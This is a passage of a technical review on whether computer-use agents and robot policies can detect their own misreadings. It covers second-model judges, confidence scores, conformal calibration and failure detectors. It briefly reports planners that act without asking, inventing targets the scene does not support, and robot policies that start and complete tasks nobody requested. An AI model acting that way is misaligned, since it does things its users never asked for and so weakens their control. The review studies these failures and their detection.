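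Hossain and colleagues also tested whether training on preferences makes judges alike. When they trained three small models with reinforcement learning, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Training at the scale of a frontier lab may have a different effect.

### What makes a check independent

A second check is useful when it works differently from the worker at the step where the error arose. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a judge helps most when it reads evidence the worker did not use.

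| Second check | What differs | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The same model again | Random variation | Its blind spots |
| Another model family | The weights, often the encoder | The image, much of the training data |
| Another view or crop | The pixels | The model's expectations and gaps |
| Page structure | The source of information about the screen | Misleading labels that the site's author wrote |
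| A depth camera | The physical measurement | The policy that interprets it |
| A program that inspects the result | The evidence and the way of checking it | A mistaken idea of what counts as success |
| A person | Perception and judgement | The screen or summary that the agent provides |

Asking the same model twice removes one-off mistakes, but the screen-reading model in Xu and Wang's study repeated most of its misreadings. Checking with a model from another family helps somewhat more. Using a model of a different strength may help even more, though it has a drawback. In Hossain and colleagues' study of text judges, the errors of frontier models and weaker open models had a correlation of only 0.07.

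When the worker and the judge have different error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, both miss

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If a frontier worker errs on 8% of cases, a frontier judge that also errs on 8%, with $r$ at 0.56, would catch about 40% of the worker's errors. An open model that errs on 34%, with $r$ at 0.07, would catch about 55% but would also reject roughly a third of the cases that the worker got right. It could serve as a cheap first check that triggers a better one, but not as the final judge.

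A weak judge may miss errors in images that stronger judges and people catch. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) shows a generated picture of a figure with several arms. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted details about which arm held the sword, the conch or the bow, but stronger judges and people correctly rejected them.

A closer crop gives the judge new pixels, and may help when the detail was too small or the model had encoded it without using it. But the worker should not choose the crop, because if it has mistaken one object for another, it will crop to the wrong object and show it clearly. Cai and colleagues tested something similar by drawing a red box around the object that each answer named. Judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with an explanation, and 50.3% with both an explanation and the box. Lee and colleagues' critic for computer-use agents may avoid part of this problem,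 since it must identify the element under the mark before judging the click.

Page structure and depth camera readings don't pass through the visual encoder, so its blind spots don't affect them. They have different errors: the page structure may include a real button that belongs to an advertisement, and a shiny surface can leave a hole in the depth image. These errors probably overlap less with a VLM's than a second VLM's would, although nobody seems to have measured the overlap. The benefit of adding these sources also disappears if the model follows the camera image or screenshot whenever it conflicts with them.

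A program that inspects files or settings can be even more independent, and in *OpenComputer* such programs agreed with people more often than a screenshot judge did. The text-only study *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gives an extreme example. Its researchers planted one of four kinds of defect, such as an outdated snapshot, in each of 24 records. Two OpenAI models accepted all 24 defective records, while a short program rejected them all and accepted the six clean ones. The researchers had written the program specifically for those four kinds of defect, so it would probably have missed a fifth kind.

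People have a different visual system from models, and they also err more independently of each other than models do, at least on text. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate comes from sampling pooled answers, and the reference answers were the majority answers of the same people, which may favour them. A person who reads only the agent's summary loses most of this independence.

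## Can an agent tell that it may have misread the screen?

Checking every click with a second model or a person is slow and expensive. If an agent could tell which clicks are doubtful, it could ask for help with those and do the rest by itself. Developers therefore look for a confidence score that is high when the agent has found the right target and low when it hasn't.

### Coverage and selective risk

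In selective prediction, a system acts only if its confidence score $s$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise it abstains, for example by asking the user or passing the screen to a stronger model. Two quantities describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = P(s \ge \tau), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P(\text{wrong} \mid s \ge \tau).$$

Coverage is the share of cases the system acts on, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Suppose an agent proposes 100 clicks, 20 of them wrong, and the wrong ones tend to have lower confidence:

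| Threshold | Clicks carried out | Wrong clicks among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| Medium | 80 | 8 | 80% | 10% |
| High | 50 | 2 | 50% | 4% |

The high threshold prevents 18 of the 20 errors but also holds back 32 correct clicks. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the risk would stay at about 20% at any threshold.

For this purpose, the confidence score only has to rank correct clicks above wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct click has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

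### Where a confidence score can come from

A developer can ask the model how sure it is, or read the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its answer. The other common approach is to request the same click several times and check how often the answers agree or how far apart the points are.

*How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) compared such signals for three small open models on ScreenSpot-Pro. The table shows the AUROC of each.

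| Signal | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates its click from 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| Probability of "correct" when asked if the click is right | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| Average token probability over the whole answer | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.816 |
| Spread of ten sampled clicks | 0.704 | 0.683 | 0.802 |
| Uncertainty about the coordinate digits, equal weights | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
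| Uncertainty about the coordinate digits, weighted by place | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

When asked to rate their clicks, the models here tended to rate wrong ones higher than right ones. The average token probability was fairly good at ranking right clicks above wrong ones, but it was far too high as an estimate of accuracy. For EvoCUA-8B, it was 83%, although only 35% of the clicks were right. On ScreenSpot-v2, a set of easier phone, web and desktop screens, it was 88%, close to the model's accuracy of 91%. Most tokens in an answer are reasoning or formatting, so the average depends little on the few digits that determine where the click lands.

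#### What a digit is worth

These models write a position as two three-digit numbers on a fixed grid. Changing a hundreds digit by one moves the click by about a tenth of the screen, often onto a different element, while changing a units digit by one usually leaves it on the same button. Li and colleagues therefore weight the uncertainty about each digit by how far a one-step change in that digit moves the click.

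They measure uncertainty by entropy, $H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d$, where $p_d$ is the probability the model gives to digit $d$. It is zero when the model is certain and about 2.3 when all ten digits are equally likely. For one coordinate, the weighted score is

$$U = \frac{100\,H_{\text{hundreds}} + 10\,H_{\text{tens}} + H_{\text{units}}}{111}.$$

Two clicks by EvoCUA-8B in the statistics program Stata show the difference this makes:

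| Click | Entropy, hundreds | Entropy, units | Average, equal weights | Average, weighted by place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.19 | 2.29 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Wrong | 2.06 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.90 |

With equal weights, the correct click looks more doubtful than the wrong one. When asked, the model gave each click a 98% chance of being right.

Most of the method's advantage comes from using only the coordinate digits. Weighting them by place value raised the AUROC by a further average of 0.02 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.07 on ScreenSpot-v2 across eight models. When EvoCUA-8B skipped the half of its ScreenSpot-Pro clicks with the highest weighted uncertainty, it avoided 78.6% of the wrong ones. However, the published figures imply that about 55% of the clicks in this test were right, compared with 35% on the whole benchmark. The test presumably left out clicks that were not in the three-digit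 format. The method also needs the probability of each digit, which providers of closed models often withhold.

### SafeGround: sample, score, calibrate, defer

Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, use only the clicks themselves, so their method also works without access to a model's internals. It has five steps:

1. Ask the model for the same click ten times, with random sampling switched on.
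2. Group nearby points into regions and give each region a share $p_i$ according to how densely the points fall in it.
3. Compute an uncertainty score from three measures of spread: how close the second-ranked region comes to the first, the entropy of the shares, and $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. The last has the most weight. It is 0 if all points fall in one region and 0.5 if two regions have equal shares.
4. Repeat this on screens with known targets, and find the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted clicks below a chosen limit.
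5. On a new screen, click if the score is within the threshold. Otherwise abstain or defer to a stronger model, in this case Gemini 3 Pro.

The fourth step allows for chance. If 25 of 100 accepted clicks on the labelled screens are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 33%, so the threshold passes if the limit is 34% but not if it is 30%. Strict limits require a lot of data. A limit of 5% requires 59 accepted clicks even if none of them are wrong.

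Wang and colleagues used a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro for calibration and tested on the rest, where Gemini alone got 53.3% of clicks right.

| Small model | Alone | Deferring to Gemini, 34% limit | Deferring to Gemini, 46% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.4% | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.8% | 55.2% | 53.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 53.7% | 50.4% |
| GTA1-7B | 46.9% | no threshold found | 53.1% |

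The combination can beat either model alone because the small model keeps the clicks it is fairly reliable on and Gemini handles the rest. But even the strictest limit in these results, 34%, allows up to about a third of the small model's accepted clicks to be wrong. That may be good enough for deciding when to use a larger model, but hardly for approving a payment. For GTA1-7B, even limits of 34% to 42% could not be met, because too many of its wrong clicks had as little spread as its correct ones.

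### What conformal calibration guarantees

SafeGround's fourth step uses conformal calibration, a family of methods that set a statistical limit on future errors using labelled cases. The guarantee takes the form "with 95% confidence, at most 34% of accepted clicks are wrong". It holds regardless of how the model works or how good the confidence score is, but with a poor score the agent accepts fewer clicks, or none.

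The limit on the error rate holds only if the new screens and the calibration screens are random draws from the same source. A redesigned website, an unfamiliar program or an updated model can break this condition. The limit is also an average over all accepted clicks, so an agent may stay within it while failing far more often in one program.

The calculation in step four is strictly valid only for a threshold chosen in advance, but SafeGround tries many thresholds on the same screens and keeps the loosest that passes. In SafeGround's own tests, the average error rate stayed below the limit. However, *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from a similar shortcut for checking statements about photographs. The error rate exceeded the limit in 11% to 21% of random splits of the data, and the target was at most 10% of splits.

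The labels can be wrong too. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) reports an audit of clicks that ScreenSpot-v2 marks as errors. Among those made by models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 20.6% had the right outcome, for example because they hit a second button with the same function. A threshold calibrated on such labels would make the agent abstain more than necessary.

### Does the best signal carry over to other models?

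*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, June 2026) is the broadest comparison of confidence methods. It covers 27 methods, tested on four open models and four sets of screens. In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and screen set, the best method examined the model's internal vectors, either with a probe trained on right and wrong clicks or by measuring how unusual the vectors were. In those 13, the best method's AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Asking the models how confident they were gave an AUROC of at most 0.72.

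For a given model, the methods that worked well on one set of screens mostly worked well on another. Across all pairs of the 16 combinations, the rankings of the methods had an average correlation of 0.71, and the highest, for one model on two sets of screens, was 0.97. But the rankings for an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had an average correlation of only 0.08 with those for three closed models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). This estimate is rough because only eight of the methods work without access to a model's internals, but a developer still needs to test the methods on the model the agent will use.

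The closed models also differed from each other. On ScreenSpot-v2, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.97 for Gemini, 0.56 for GPT-5.4 and 0.52 for Claude. Gemini's result may be a special case. It got only 44.7% of these easy clicks right, compared with 87.0% for GPT-5.4, so many of its errors may have been unusual and easy to recognise. For Claude, no signal had an AUROC above 0.73 on any set of screens.

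An uncertainty score can rank clicks well without giving a useful safety margin. Kumar and colleagues used conformal calibration to draw a circle around each click that should contain the centre of the target 90% of the time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the basic version needed a radius of 833 to 1,547 pixels for the open models, enough to cover most of a screen. For Gemini, the circles contained the centre 88.4% of the time, slightly below the intended 90%, which the researchers suggest was because the calibration and test cases differed.

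### When a wrong click is consistent

All the signals based on repeated answers can miss errors that the model makes consistently. If a model puts 98% of its probability on the wrong button, ten samples will all land there 82% of the time. The entropy of the digits will also be low, because it comes from the same probabilities, so the agent will look certain even though it is wrong. Xu and Wang found that small screen readers repeat most of their misreadings, and there is now direct evidence of this in frontier models.

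In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) had GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash click on 260 targets, most of them from ScreenSpot-Pro. When called a second time, each model repeated between 64% and 83% of its errors, clicking on nearly the same wrong point. They then tested an alarm that stops a click if a second click lands farther away than 1.5% of the screen's longer side. The second click came either from the same model or from another one (Gemini for GPT and Claude, Claude for Gemini).

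| Agent | Risk without alarm | Same model: coverage | Same model: risk | Other model: coverage | Other model: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 8.9% | 95.8% | 7.6% | 85.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17.3% | 91.1% | 12.2% | 78.5% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.3% | 90.4% | 22.1% | 78.5% | 16.7% |

Asking GPT-6.1 a second time caught only 4 of its 23 wrong clicks, while comparing its answers with Gemini's caught 14. Part of this advantage comes from stopping more clicks. The comparison with Gemini stopped 37, including 23 that were correct. When both methods let through the same share of clicks, the error rate among those clicks was only 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points lower with a second model.

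Repeated errors put a floor under the risk. If a share $e$ of clicks is wrong and a share $\rho$ of those errors repeats, then even an alarm that never stops a correct click leaves a risk of

$$\frac{\rho e}{1 - e + \rho e}.$$

For GPT-6.1, with $e$ at 8.9% and $\rho$ at 83%, this is 7.5%. Stopping clicks at smaller disagreements lowers $\rho$, but the same-model alarm's lowest risk at any setting was 7.0%. SafeGround draws ten samples instead of two, so it catches errors that appear only occasionally, but drawing more samples can't reveal an error that appears in every one.

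Text models have the same problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an experiment that drew 15 samples per question and measured how much they disagreed. This measure detected errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.88, but for errors that were the same in every sample its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

Sometimes several models agree on the wrong target. In an example from *GUI-Primitives* (2026), one instruction referred to a partly hidden item and another to a fully visible one, but Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 clicked on the partly hidden item for both instructions. Shi and colleagues compared all three of their models on 600 further targets, with a closer second look at each. The models agreed on 499 targets, and 29 of those clicks (5.8%) were wrong. These 29 errors made up more than half of those remaining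 in the researchers' best system.

Altering the picture is a stronger test than repeating the question, because it reveals an error when the answer should change but doesn't. But in 28 of the 97 cases in one figure-reading set in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026), none of the available edits exposed the error. A probe trained on labelled errors might catch some of the errors that edits miss, since it can learn which kinds of screen a model gets wrong even when the model's answers are consistent. The June benchmark's averages don't show whether the probes do this.

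### Looking again before abstaining

An agent can also gather more evidence before it gives up. The simplest way is to crop the screenshot around the first click, enlarge the crop and ask the model again. Doing this for each of 200 ScreenSpot-Pro targets cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's error rate from 35.5% to 12.5% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 22% to 13%. GPT-6.1's fell only from 11.5% to 10%, which could be chance.

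Shi and colleagues tested zooming only when the agent seemed unsure, meaning that two clicks by the same model disagreed. This missed most of the errors that a closer look would have corrected. Gemini's error rate fell only to 31.0%, and the other two models showed no clear improvement.

In *UI-Zoomer*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for zooming selectively. Their system samples eight boxes around the target and zooms if the boxes overlap too little or the token probabilities are too low. It uses a larger crop when the boxes are further apart. The system raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 27.6% to 41.0%. They also report that an older method, which crops every screenshot repeatedly, lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 from 81.8% to 77.2% and took about 11 times as long.

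The two findings are compatible. A crop can remove the target or the surroundings that identify it, and if a model already does well on easy screens, more of its correct answers can become wrong. On hard screens, the frontier models improved or held steady with a single crop. Zooming every time also took less compute for them than making two calls to decide whether to zoom.

A confidence threshold set for a model's first look at an image may also fail to limit errors after a second look. Xu and colleagues showed this with the older model LLaVA-1.5, which judged whether objects were present in photographs. With the threshold set to keep false statements below 5% of those it asserted, the model could assert only 18% of the statements in a balanced set. Enlarged crops gave it more evidence for objects that were there, but sometimes also made absent objects look more plausible. When the researchers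 added the crops and kept the old threshold, the error rate exceeded the 5% limit in all 300 random splits.

The remedy was to calibrate the threshold on the scores produced after the second look. With a guaranteed limit of 10%, the model could then assert 32% of statements, compared with 23% without crops. At a limit of 5%, looking again lowered the share from 14% to 6%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the stricter statistical correction required when trying more decision rules. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on screens, but an agent that zooms before clicking would need the same recalibration.

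The agent may also need a different kind of second look. Enlarging a photograph does little to help determine whether a cup is to the left or right of a plate. Xu and colleagues instead mirrored the image, which should make a true statement about left and right false. Comparing the model's responses to the two versions raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.77. Turning photographs upside down to check "above" and "below" failed completely, probably because the model's training images were too different.

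For clicks, the best results came from zooming in and using a second model. When GPT-6.1 and Gemini both zoomed in and the agent acted only if they agreed, it carried out 87.7% of the 260 clicks, and 2.6% of those were wrong. In a task with 50 clicks of this difficulty, the agent would stop about six times. If errors were independent, the chance that all the other clicks were right would be about 31%, compared with about 2% without this check. A real agent should do better, because everyday clicks are easier than most of these. Still, six interruptions are a lot for one task, and a person who relies on the agent's own description to answer them may approve the misreading.

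## Can a robot tell when it should not act?

A computer-use agent that is unsure about a click can leave the screen as it is until someone answers, but a robot may not be able to pause safely. If it stops while carrying a hot pan, it still has to put the pan down somewhere, and pulling its arm back may knock something over.

A robot also makes many more decisions. In simulation, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 plan new movements every 8 to 10 time steps, or about a dozen times in a typical successful attempt. If each plan had an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, the robot would interrupt about 11% of the attempts that were going well. Errors also take time to show. For example, a misjudged position may look harmless until the gripper closes and misses the object.

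### Asking which bowl

Early research on robots that ask for help dealt mainly with unclear instructions. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had a language model propose four possible next steps, plus "an option not listed here". They then kept the steps whose probability passed a threshold set by conformal calibration. If one step remained, the robot carried it out, and if several remained, it asked a person to choose. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave should ask which one if a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are in front of it.

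In one test, a physical robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, but its instructions included only some of those tastes. It succeeded in 74% of trials when it could ask for help, compared with 38% without help, but it asked in 92% of trials.

The method's guarantee assumes that the language model receives a correct list of the objects. If a detector reports the metal bowl as plastic, the robot may act without asking for help. Ren and colleagues left uncertainty about perception to future work.

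Newer planners can look at the scene themselves, but they still act when they shouldn't. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) used a language model to group the cases in which GPT-5.4, planning for a robot, failed to abstain. In the largest group, 964 cases, GPT-5.4 picked one of several possible targets without asking. In 430 cases it invented a target that the scene did not support, and in 134 it assumed something unverified about an object's state. These last two groups could include misreadings of the scene, but the grouping doesn't separate them from guesses.

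### Starting without a task

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six robot policies stay still when nobody has given them a task. The tests used LIBERO-Goal, in which ten tasks share one simulated kitchen, and ran each policy from the same 200 starting scenes, changing only the instruction. A robot counted as still if it touched nothing, completed no task and moved its hand less than 5 cm.

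With an empty instruction, all six policies started moving in all 200 episodes, and five often completed a task nobody had requested. None stayed still after "do something" or "xxx" either. This is probably because every training demonstration shows the robot carrying out an instruction, and some developers delete the moments when it stands still, so the policies have no examples of waiting to learn from.

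Two versions of GR00T also received impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese". They started acting every time and completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes. When the instruction named a different task that was possible, they did that task in 92% and 96% of episodes. The instruction determined which task they did but had no effect on whether they started.

Jang and colleagues tried adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction. They also built a gate, a program that compares the first movements planned for the instruction with those planned for an empty instruction. If the two differ by no more than random variation would explain, the gate keeps the arm still.

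| Policy | Completed a task with an empty instruction | Success on real instructions | Success with the added sentence | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 73.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, retrained by the researchers | 63.0% | 92.5% | 88.0% | 91.5% |
| Evo-1 | 56.5% | 92.0% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 43.5% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% | 95.5% | 82.0% | 95.5% |
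| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 75.5% | 1.0% | 67.5% |

The added sentence never kept a robot still, and it ruined SmolVLA's performance on real instructions. The gate worked well for five policies, holding the arm still in at least 96% of the episodes without a real task. But for π0.5, it let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22% of the real instructions. Many of the blocked instructions asked for the task that π0.5 does by default, which makes sense because the plans with and without that instruction would be nearly the same.

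The researchers also retrained GR00T three times with examples of holding still when the instruction contained no task. In 1,800 episodes with no task in the instruction, the retrained policies never completed one, and they did about as well as before on real instructions. But the arm often drifted. One of the three policies kept it within 5 cm in at least 87.5% of episodes for every type of input, while another did so in only 1% of episodes for one type.

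Retraining did not help when the instruction named an object missing from the scene. All three retrained policies began acting every time and completed some task in 66% to 70% of episodes, compared with 63.5% without this training. A robot has to look at the scene to know it should refuse such an instruction, because the wording doesn't reveal that the object is missing. The policies had apparently learned to recognise sentences that contain no task, but not to check the scene.

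### When every proposed movement is bad

Some developers generate several candidate movements and have a scoring program choose the best. This doesn't help if all of them are unsafe. Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *BOKBO* (short for "Best of K Bad Options"), added a way to reject the winner:

1. A program makes several versions of the policy's planned movement, eight in the main test, by adding random noise.
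2. A scorer picks the best version.
3. A small network estimates the risk that this version is unsafe, using the camera images, the arm's position, the planned movement and the task.
4. The robot abstains if the estimate is above a threshold set on labelled examples.

"Unsafe" here means that the robot pushes too hard. The limit for each task is 10 newtons above a force near the highest in expert demonstrations, with a minimum limit of 50 newtons. A uniform limit of 50 newtons classed 45% of the candidates as unsafe, compared with 8.6% under the task-specific limits, because even experts usually exceed 50 newtons when handling the butter.

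#### Why disagreement between candidates failed

A cheaper approach would be to abstain when the candidates disagree. But if the policy plans the movement $a_0$, candidate $i$ is $a_i = a_0 + \sigma\xi_i$, where $\xi_i$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The difference between two candidates is

$$a_i - a_j = \sigma(\xi_i - \xi_j).$$

The policy's own plan cancels out, so the disagreement contains no information about what the robot sees. In the experiments, the disagreement correlated at 0.98 with the noise strength and almost not at all with unsafe force. The policy's confidence in the chosen movement failed in the same way. The learned risk estimate had a correlation of 0.38 with unsafe force, in absolute value.

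Both low-compute signals improved, to correlations of 0.20 and 0.25, when the candidates came from the policy's own random sampling. This is closer to how SafeGround samples clicks. However, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that variation between a fixed model's actions mostly reflects inherent randomness and is a weak indicator of gaps in its training.

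#### What "86% of splits" means

Singh and colleagues aimed to keep unsafe movements below 5% of those the robot carried out. They repeatedly split their data at random into training, calibration and test sets. The unsafe share in the test set was within the limit in 86% of these splits. The median unsafe share was 2.7%, and the robot carried out 78% of the proposed movements.

Some of the other 14% of splits may have exceeded the limit by chance. If each test part had 75 decisions, like the calibration parts, the robot carried out about 58 movements in each, and three unsafe ones were enough to exceed the limit. With a true unsafe rate of 2.7%, this would happen about a fifth of the time.

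The published guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because the rule for choosing the threshold limits unsafe movements to 5% of all decisions, including those in which the robot abstains. If the robot acts on 78% of decisions, up to 6.4% of its movements could be unsafe under this rule.

In a larger run, BOKBO reduced the unsafe share from 8.6% to 3.1% while carrying out 80% of movements. An ordinary threshold chosen on held-out data did almost as well on average (3.4%), but its results varied much more. Without retraining, BOKBO's risk estimate also transferred poorly to another policy, meeting the limit in only 42% of splits.

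All these tests ran in simulation. The researchers plan to have a fallback policy take over when BOKBO abstains on a real robot, but what that policy should do in the middle of a task remains an open question.

### Detecting a failing attempt

Other detectors monitor the policy's internal vectors while it works. *SAFE* (2025) trained a small network on vectors from successful and failed attempts. The network's score rises when an attempt starts to resemble earlier failures, and conformal calibration sets an alarm threshold for each point in the attempt. On simulated tasks left out of training, the better of two versions had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative and at most 0.62 for measures based on the policy's token probabilities.

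SAFE was also tested on a real Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. In the two published examples of failure, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how familiar the robot's situation is, compared with the same stage of successful demonstrations. A network is trained to predict a random list of +1s and −1s assigned to each step of a demonstration. If the network cannot distinguish $n$ steps, its best prediction is the average of their lists, and the squared entries of that average have an expected value of $1/n$. A large output therefore indicates an unusual situation. A second stage, fitted on labelled successes and failures, converts the output into a probability of success.

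For π0.5 in simulation, VLAConf's AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.731 for a simple classifier trained on the same policy's vectors. Briefly handing the riskiest 10% of attempts to an expert policy raised success from 88.7% to 94.7%, while choosing attempts at random gave 89.7%. However, Huang and colleagues selected the attempts after seeing each one in full, which a working robot cannot do.

VLAConf's results on a real Franka arm are less convincing. The score was the average squared gap between the stated probability of success and the outcome (0 or 1), over 151 attempts at three tasks. For towel folding, which succeeded half the time, the gap was 0.271, but always answering "50%" would have given 0.25. On the other two tasks, always stating the task's actual success rate would also have done slightly better. Those success rates were known only afterwards, but the scores still don't show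 that VLAConf can tell good attempts from bad ones on a real robot.

Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, retrained the OpenVLA policy itself to give its chosen actions higher probabilities in successful attempts than in failed ones. In simulation, the AUROC of this confidence rose from 0.449 to 0.733 when measured by the least certain of each action's seven components. Average task success fell from 58% to 55%. Confidence averaged over all seven components, which the retraining targeted, reached an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.61 to 0.64 for three small probes on the unmodified policy. The difference from the best probe could be due to chance, and a probe does not change the robot's movements. Godwin did not test raising an alarm or stopping the robot.

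### What a false alarm costs

A good AUROC doesn't show that stopping the robot is worthwhile. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if every alarm makes it reset the scene and start again. If a share $p$ of attempts would fail, the highest affordable false-alarm rate among good attempts is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{S}{C},$$

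where $S$ is the average cost saved per failing attempt and $C$ is the cost of needlessly stopping a good one.

Suppose a reset takes 1 unit of time and a typical successful attempt takes 0.1. A failed attempt requires a reset anyway, so stopping it at the start saves only its running time, about 0.23 units. A needless stop adds a reset and another try, which together take up to about 1.3 units. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, so even a detector that caught every failure at the start would save time overall only if its false-alarm rate stayed below about 3%. For π0.5, the limit was between 2.0% and 2.4%.

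Real detectors had much less room for error. One raised an alarm when the robot's hand stayed still for too long. It caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but so late that it could reduce costs only if its false-alarm rate was 1% or lower, and the actual rate was 7.3%. A detector modelled on SAFE had a false-alarm rate of 26.5%, although the researchers had set its threshold for 5%. No detector was shown to reduce costs for either policy at normal strength. The SAFE-type detector did so in three of six tests with weakened policies, which failed more often.

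This calculation includes only time and resets. If a failing robot might break something or hurt someone, $S$ is much larger, and many more false alarms would be acceptable.

Besides resetting, a robot can continue or attempt a recovery. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted simulated attempts from saved moments more than 128,000 times to test which responses could still lead to success. Of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures, only 14 contained a moment from which simply continuing had a good chance of success. Adding the option of a scripted recovery, in which the robot pauses, releases any object it holds and backs away, raised the number to 34. For a weakened version of the policy, however, recovery had a good chance in 41 of 87 failures, compared with 51 for continuing. A robot therefore needs to know which response suits the situation as well as when to interrupt.

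### Misreading or just failing?

SAFE, VLAConf and CalVLA predict whether the robot's attempt will succeed, and BOKBO predicts excessive force. None of these detectors are trained on examples labelled as visual misreadings, so a dropped cup can trigger the same alarm whether the robot misjudged the cup's position or gripped it badly.

*Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) comes closer to addressing perception. Before the robot moves, the system checks how unusual the combination of scene and instruction is, and halts if it is too unfamiliar. But a robot may read an unfamiliar scene correctly and misread a familiar one, for instance when a frozen camera keeps supplying a normal-looking image.

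A detector that uses the policy's vectors may also share the policy's visual errors, much as a judge can share an agent's. VLAConf's results under changed lighting hint at this problem. π0.5 usually succeeded, but VLAConf seems to have assigned very high confidence to a few failed attempts. One remedy is to train the detector on attempts with altered images and instructions. In *SAFECAST* (2026), this improved on SAFE in simulation and on real robots.

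| System | What makes the robot ask, stop or raise an alarm | Real-robot test |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Several plausible next steps | Yes |
| Izzo and colleagues | An unfamiliar scene and instruction | Yes |
| *SAFE* | Resemblance to earlier failures | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues (VLAConf) | A low estimated chance of success | Yes, for the estimates only |
| Jang and colleagues (gate) | A plan that ignores the instruction | No |
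| Singh and colleagues (BOKBO) | A high predicted risk of excessive force | No |
| Godwin (CalVLA) | No alarm, only a confidence score | No |

Researchers could test specifically for misreading by placing a look-alike beside the requested object and recording which one the arm approaches. A useful detector would raise an alarm before the robot touches the wrong object, without false alarms when it chooses the right one. It would also have to work when the wrong movement is smooth and familiar, as it often is when π0.5 reaches for a target it learned in training.
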